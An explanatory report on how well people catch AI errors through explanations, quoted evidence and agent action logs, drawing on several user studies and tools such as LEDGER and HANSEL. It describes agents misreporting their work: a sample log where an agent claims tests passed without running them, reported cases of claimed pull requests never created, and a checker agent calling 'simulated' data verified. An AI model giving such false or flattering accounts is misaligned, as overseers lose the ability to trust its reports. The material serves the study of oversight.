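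In a study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, people checked answers that an AI had extracted from a document, which is closer to the owner's task. Each of the 162 participants reviewed five answers for each of three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong.

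The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, for plausible wrong ones. For an article in which researchers had used motion-activated cameras, the wrong answer was drones with thermal cameras. One group of 54 people could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the share of answers they accepted did. These two figures are enough to work out how many wrong answers each group caught. If $c$ is the share of wrong answers that people rejected and $g$ the share of correct answers that they accepted, then

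$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7g + 0.3c, \qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7g + 0.3(1-c).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$c = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} + 0.3}{0.6}.$$

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (arithmetic) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
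| Correct answers rejected (arithmetic) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

People with the explanation therefore had a false acceptance rate of about 60%, compared with 26% for people with the article and 19% for people with the paragraphs. These rates are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Irons and colleagues show their own figures in a chart without stating the percentages. They found that the explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups, and they report no significant difference between the article and paragraph groups.

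The overall accuracy figures are close because 70% of the answers were correct and people with the explanation rejected almost none of those. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, this group would have been the most accurate of the three, just as Judge A, who accepts everything, overtook Judge B.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes ignored the instruction and explained that an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. An AI that honestly tried to check the answers would probably have misled people less. But the result still matters to a principal who asks an agent to defend its own work, because the agent may look for reasons to support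 what it has already written.

People's own ratings were a poor guide to which kind of help worked best. Those who saw the explanation rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for those with the article. They also rated their help as more useful, yet they missed the most errors. Confidence in individual judgments was about the same in all three groups.

### When the evidence is one click away

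In the CSIRO study, people who saw the explanation couldn't open the article, but many AI products provide both. *Show me the evidence* tested this combination with 208 people, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some neither. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

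People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when they saw neither, but these differences were not significant. The researchers suggest that the explanations did little harm because they quoted the evidence and described how it led to the verdict, which made flaws easier to notice.

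This conflicts with Si and colleagues' finding that people given both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were right only 43% of the time. Part of the reason may be that those people had to choose between true and false, while people in this study could ask for more research. They could therefore avoid accepting a wrong verdict they doubted, even without knowing the right answer. This study's evidence was also shorter, with two documents instead of ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each.

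The study can't show how much the evidence protected people, because every group could open it. With about 70 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest effect of the explanations.

Participants given an explanation were less likely to open every document (55% and 57% in the groups with explanations, compared with 83% without one). Nearly everyone opened at least one document, which the researchers contrast with earlier studies where only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the evidence next to the answer may therefore matter as much as providing it.

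People who trusted the AI more also relied somewhat less on the evidence. By contrast, people in early trial sessions, who judged whether each claim was true with no time limit, often concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation.

The researchers wanted to study how people use the AI, so they changed the question and added a five-minute limit. A principal who wants an independent judgment might prefer the original version, though only three people had tried it.

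### Answers that depend on the whole document

A few paragraphs are enough to check an answer that depends on one sentence, such as the location of a study, but they may not be enough to check a summary or a list. Irons and colleagues found no difference in accuracy on simple answers between people given the full article, the paragraphs or the AI's explanation. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

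People with the paragraphs also accepted fewer lists and summaries than people with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm an answer, people may have preferred to reject it. This could explain the paragraph group's higher rate of false rejections. The comparison of simple and complex answers was exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

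*Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) describes the same trade-off. A person has to read the whole text to be sure of finding every relevant detail, but that is often too slow. Irons and colleagues report that people in that study worked faster with excerpts but were more likely to miss key information.

Missing evidence can mislead a careful reader. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge a statement in only 81.5% of cases, and people were less accurate in the other cases. One person had to judge the false statement that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The paragraphs mentioned only a couple of tours, and the person guessed that the statement was true.

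The owner faces this problem with every contract that the agent left off its list. No single quotation can show that a contract has no renewal clause, because the clause could be on another page. She can check the three listed contracts from excerpts, since a quotation can show that a contract renews automatically, but for the other 37 she needs the whole text, or at least a search of it.

### Who selects the evidence

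The way excerpts are chosen can also bias them. In the CSIRO study, a search program ranked the article's paragraphs by how many words they shared with the AI's answer, so a wrong answer influenced which evidence people saw. People still caught about 81% of wrong answers, perhaps because the researchers had invented those answers and the article offered little support for them. In a large collection of documents, a search based on a wrong answer might well find a paragraph that seems to confirm it.

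In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI that gave the verdict also chose the quotations. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which rules out invented quotations but not selective ones. The researchers warned raters that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. *Show me the evidence* also warns that an AI could support a false claim by quoting real documents out of context, and that this may be harder to notice when the documents are long.

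People also need to know where the evidence comes from. *Show me the evidence* left out the sources' names so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this and tried to guess how reliable each document was from its format and language. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, which is risky because AI models can invent convincing numbers.

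Suppose one of the owner's contracts has a 24-month term on page 2 and a clause on page 9 that then renews it for another year. An agent that stopped reading at page 2 could quote the term accurately and conclude that the contract doesn't renew. The quotation would pass a word-for-word check, and the owner would have no reason to turn to page 9.

She can avoid this by choosing the evidence herself, for example by searching all 40 contracts for words from her own definition, such as "renew", "extend" and "notice". Scanned contracts need text recognition first, and the search could still miss unusual wording. She could also ask a second agent to pull out the relevant clauses without seeing the first agent's list, though none of these studies tested that.

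For each contract the agent left off the list, she could also ask it to quote the sentence about what happens when the term ends. If the agent can't find one, she should read that contract herself.

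## Can people check an agent's work from the log of its actions?

The owner can check the agent's list against the contracts, but she needs the action log to see how the agent produced it. On OverclaimBench, a program found the unopened files by comparing the logs with the reports. A person has to find such gaps by reading or searching the log.

### What a log contains

Suppose the owner also asks the agent to repair a small program that reminds her before each contract renews. The log of this job might look like this:

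| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's text | "I'll correct the dates and then run the tests." |
| 2 | Command | Change the date calculation in the reminder program |
| | Result | File saved |
| 3 | Command | Search the file of tests for the word "renewal" |
| | Result | Four matching lines |
| 4 | Agent's text | "The tests cover renewal dates, so the fix works." |
| 5 | Agent's final message | "I corrected the reminder dates, and all tests pass." |

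The agent never ran the tests. Only entry 3 involves them, and it is just a search for a word in a test file. To catch the false claim, the owner has to notice that an entry is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

The log itself consists of the commands and their results, which the software around the agent records as they happen. The agent wrote entries 1, 4 and 5, which are narration. Someone who reads only the narration sees a consistent account in which the agent planned to run the tests and then reported that they passed. The same model wrote the narration and the final message, so the narration can't be used to confirm the message.

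The agent also influences the log itself, because it chooses the commands. If it ran a command that only printed "all tests pass", those words would appear among the results, so the owner has to read each result together with the command that produced it.

### How much of the log reaches the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a real session much like this one. The agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only twelve actions, and every command was a text search of the test files. Another agent reported creating a pull request but never ran a command that would create one.

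Their study covers 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding conversations that Yang and colleagues also used. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself.

To measure how much of the work a reader could infer, the researchers also gave an AI model only the report, asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands, and compared its list with the log. The average F1 score was 0.20, so the report gave little idea of the process. Reports were about as incomplete in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code as in other sessions (a difference of 1.6 percentage points). A principal therefore can't use a report's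 brevity as a warning sign.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They wrote the report $R$, the plan $P$ and the log $L$ as sequences of action types and calculated

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

$LCS$ is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and $|R|$ is the length of the report's sequence. In the reminder example, the plan and the report are both "write, run", while the log is "write, read". The index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the report matches the plan better than it matches the work.

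Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, but the index tended to be higher when the log departed further from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from the formula itself. If the log contains every planned step in order, then any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, so the index can't be positive.

The action types are also coarse. In the session with the text searches, the researchers counted the searches as running commands, the same type they would have used for a real test run. The finding is still a reason for care with the report when an agent has changed course, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

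### Three studies of people reading a log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides the most direct evidence on whether people can find errors from an agent's log. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots, so its log mixes narration with a record of what appeared on screen. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

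In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

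In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two. Reading a log helps little if the reader checks the agent's final message against the agent's own narration.

Participants also found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People judged whether finished answers were correct.

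| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of these differences. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that answer as correct for some tasks.

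People's explanations show why the flowchart may have done badly. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked sensible, and one wrote that they "could follow a similar process". A flowchart of the aquarium task could show an agent finding the website, looking up the prices and doing the sum, which would look sensible even if one price were a guess.

### Faster checking, the same missed errors

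The third study compared Magentic-UI's usual log with a new interface built around the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the log for four and the new interface for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could also search the web.

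The paper reports average accuracy and confidence for different kinds of verdicts, and these averages are enough to work out how many verdicts of each kind there were:

| | Usual log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (arithmetic) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (arithmetic) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
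| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The false acceptance rate was about 46% with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the usual log, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts could have helped them decide what to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. These averages come from only 11 wrong acceptances per display, but the direction of the change is worrying.

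The check marks are a likely cause. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a green check mark. Clicking on it took participants to the passages the agent had relied on, which made checking quicker but didn't give them an independent source.

The list also couldn't show what the agent had never looked for. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either display.

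The study was too small to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and even the time saved in catching wrong answers could be due to chance. Participants also knew they were there to look for errors, and several said they would put in less effort in everyday life.

### Evidence that nobody used

Readers can miss more in a longer log, but it may also contain more evidence of what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 68 of them (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it.

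Agents ignored this evidence, and no people took part in any of the runs, so the 88% isn't an estimate of how often a human reviewer would miss it. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

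The 72% is also uncertain. An AI model, Claude, read the logs and identified the contradictions, and the study has no human check of Claude's labels. Claude was looking for the cause of a known failure, which is easier than noticing a problem in a run that might have gone well. The study also left out successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence to correct themselves. Although the study's title includes "long-horizon", many of the runs were short, with a median of nine steps in the larger of the two main groups.

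In 25 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search of the logs found these crashes. People had earlier read the same logs to decide which agent was responsible, and in 21 of the 25 runs they blamed an agent other than the one that crashed. Those agents may have made mistakes too, but the labels don't show that the software produced the final answer.

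People can also overlook evidence they produce themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants missed a hidden defect that their own checks had exposed. They were checking short programs, and a contradiction among hundreds of log entries would probably be harder to recognize.

### Can review keep pace?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies currently build and deploy agents undermines human oversight. Agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can examine them, and people who approve one step after another stop paying attention. Long use of automation also weakens the skills that reviewers need, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when an agent goes badly wrong. If developers train agents on these hasty approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell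 and her coauthors think that better tools would help, but that reviewers also need protection from fatigue, such as breaks and rotation between tasks.

Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment. The evidence they cite for declining skills comes partly from people's own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it doesn't show how quickly someone gets worse at reading logs. The argument is strongest for people who must approve an agent's actions while it works. It is weaker for the owner, who can wait until the agent has finished and then read only the entries that matter.

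*HANSEL* examined the logs of 96 web tasks, which averaged about 12 steps each, and found that a person would need only 25% of the steps to verify the answers. The rest were things like scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Two researchers took about 20 hours to pick out the needed steps, so reading just those steps saves time only if something other than a person selects them.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, propose a way to do this by linking each claim in a report to the log entries that support it. Their system works in three steps:

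1. A program copies the agent's messages, commands and results into a permanent record.
2. An AI model groups the entries into units, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting files or testing a change.
3. The model connects these with labeled links. A "supports" link runs from a piece of evidence to a claim, and a "checked by" link runs from a change to the test that checked it.

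The reviewer starts from a claim, follows its links back to the original log entries and opens them. In the reminder example, the claim that all tests pass would probably have no link to a test run, so the reviewer would see that the entry is missing.

In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. It considered what should happen if a point on the route didn't exist only after its first test run had passed. It then added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, but the links showed which behavior each run had covered. The links address a common kind of false claim, in which an agent treats a narrow test as proof that everything works.

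### When the link itself is wrong

Only the first step of this process is mechanical. After that, the model decides what supports what, and Kim and colleagues warn that these decisions can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Reviewers can check the links against the original entries, but they save little time if they have to check every one, and otherwise they rely on another AI's account of the work.

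Automatically linking claims to log entries can fail badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to match claims to log entries where simple rules couldn't. A person then checked 99 of these claims against the log and found no action that supported 63 of them. The model had accepted 37 of those 63.

These were the harder claims, since the rules had already dealt with the easy ones. FaithDetector did much better with a stronger model, so the failure isn't inevitable. But links that favor the agent are the dangerous ones, because they make a false claim look supported by evidence.

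Claims about outcomes are especially hard to link to log entries. The command that edited a file is enough to support a claim that the agent edited it, but a claim that the program now works needs an entry showing a test, and the reviewer has to judge whether that test was adequate. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two sets of human labels for whether an agent had really verified its work agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

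A correct link can also lead to a misleading log entry. Suppose a search matches more than 20 documents, but the tool displays only the first 20 and prints "found 20 documents". If the agent reports that there are 20 documents, a person who follows the link will see a log entry that supports this false claim. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool output that omitted such details with output that disclosed them. Agents overclaimed much less when they received the disclosures. AI models that checked the claims against the output reversed their verdicts in most cases when they saw the fuller version.

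### Do links make people more accurate?

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people judge work more accurately with LEDGER. *HANSEL* comes closest to such a test. Its software picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer, restores them as the agent saw them, including any filters it had set, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with these pages and half with ordinary source links. They had access to the full list of the agent's steps in both conditions.

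Participants submitted the right answer in 82.1% of trials with the linked pages and 75.0% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.29). When the agent had been wrong, they submitted the right answer in 67.9% of trials with the linked pages (19 of 28) and 60.7% without them (17 of 28). Participants who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the linked pages and 168 seconds without them, a statistically significant difference. Their confidence was also higher with the linked pages, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82.

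The third study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which also linked its list of requirements to the log, found a similar pattern. Across the two studies, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 using the linked ones. These totals are rough because HANSEL's participants had to supply the right answer, while the others only had to reject the wrong one. The studies don't rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the clearest benefits so far are in speed.

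Some of HANSEL's participants used the linked pages to start their own search. Others mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer. HANSEL suggests that the software could flag uncertain steps or ask people to inspect a particular page before accepting an answer, but the study didn't test either idea.

Links probably help most when the error lies in the agent's steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's finished work either as a chat or as a diagram of its workflow. Those with the diagram understood better what the agent had done. The diagram helped more clearly with finding two errors that were visible in the workflow's structure, one of them a missing connection between two steps. It helped little with a third, where the agent had treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a real European location. The steps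 looked normal, so finding that error required someone to doubt the place itself.

The log is therefore much more useful for some of the owner's questions than for others. Without reading the narration, she can search for each contract's file name to see whether the agent opened the file, and for the test command to see whether the agent ran the tests. But if the agent opened a contract and misread the renewal clause, the log will still show that it opened the right file, so she will have to read the clause herself to catch the mistake.
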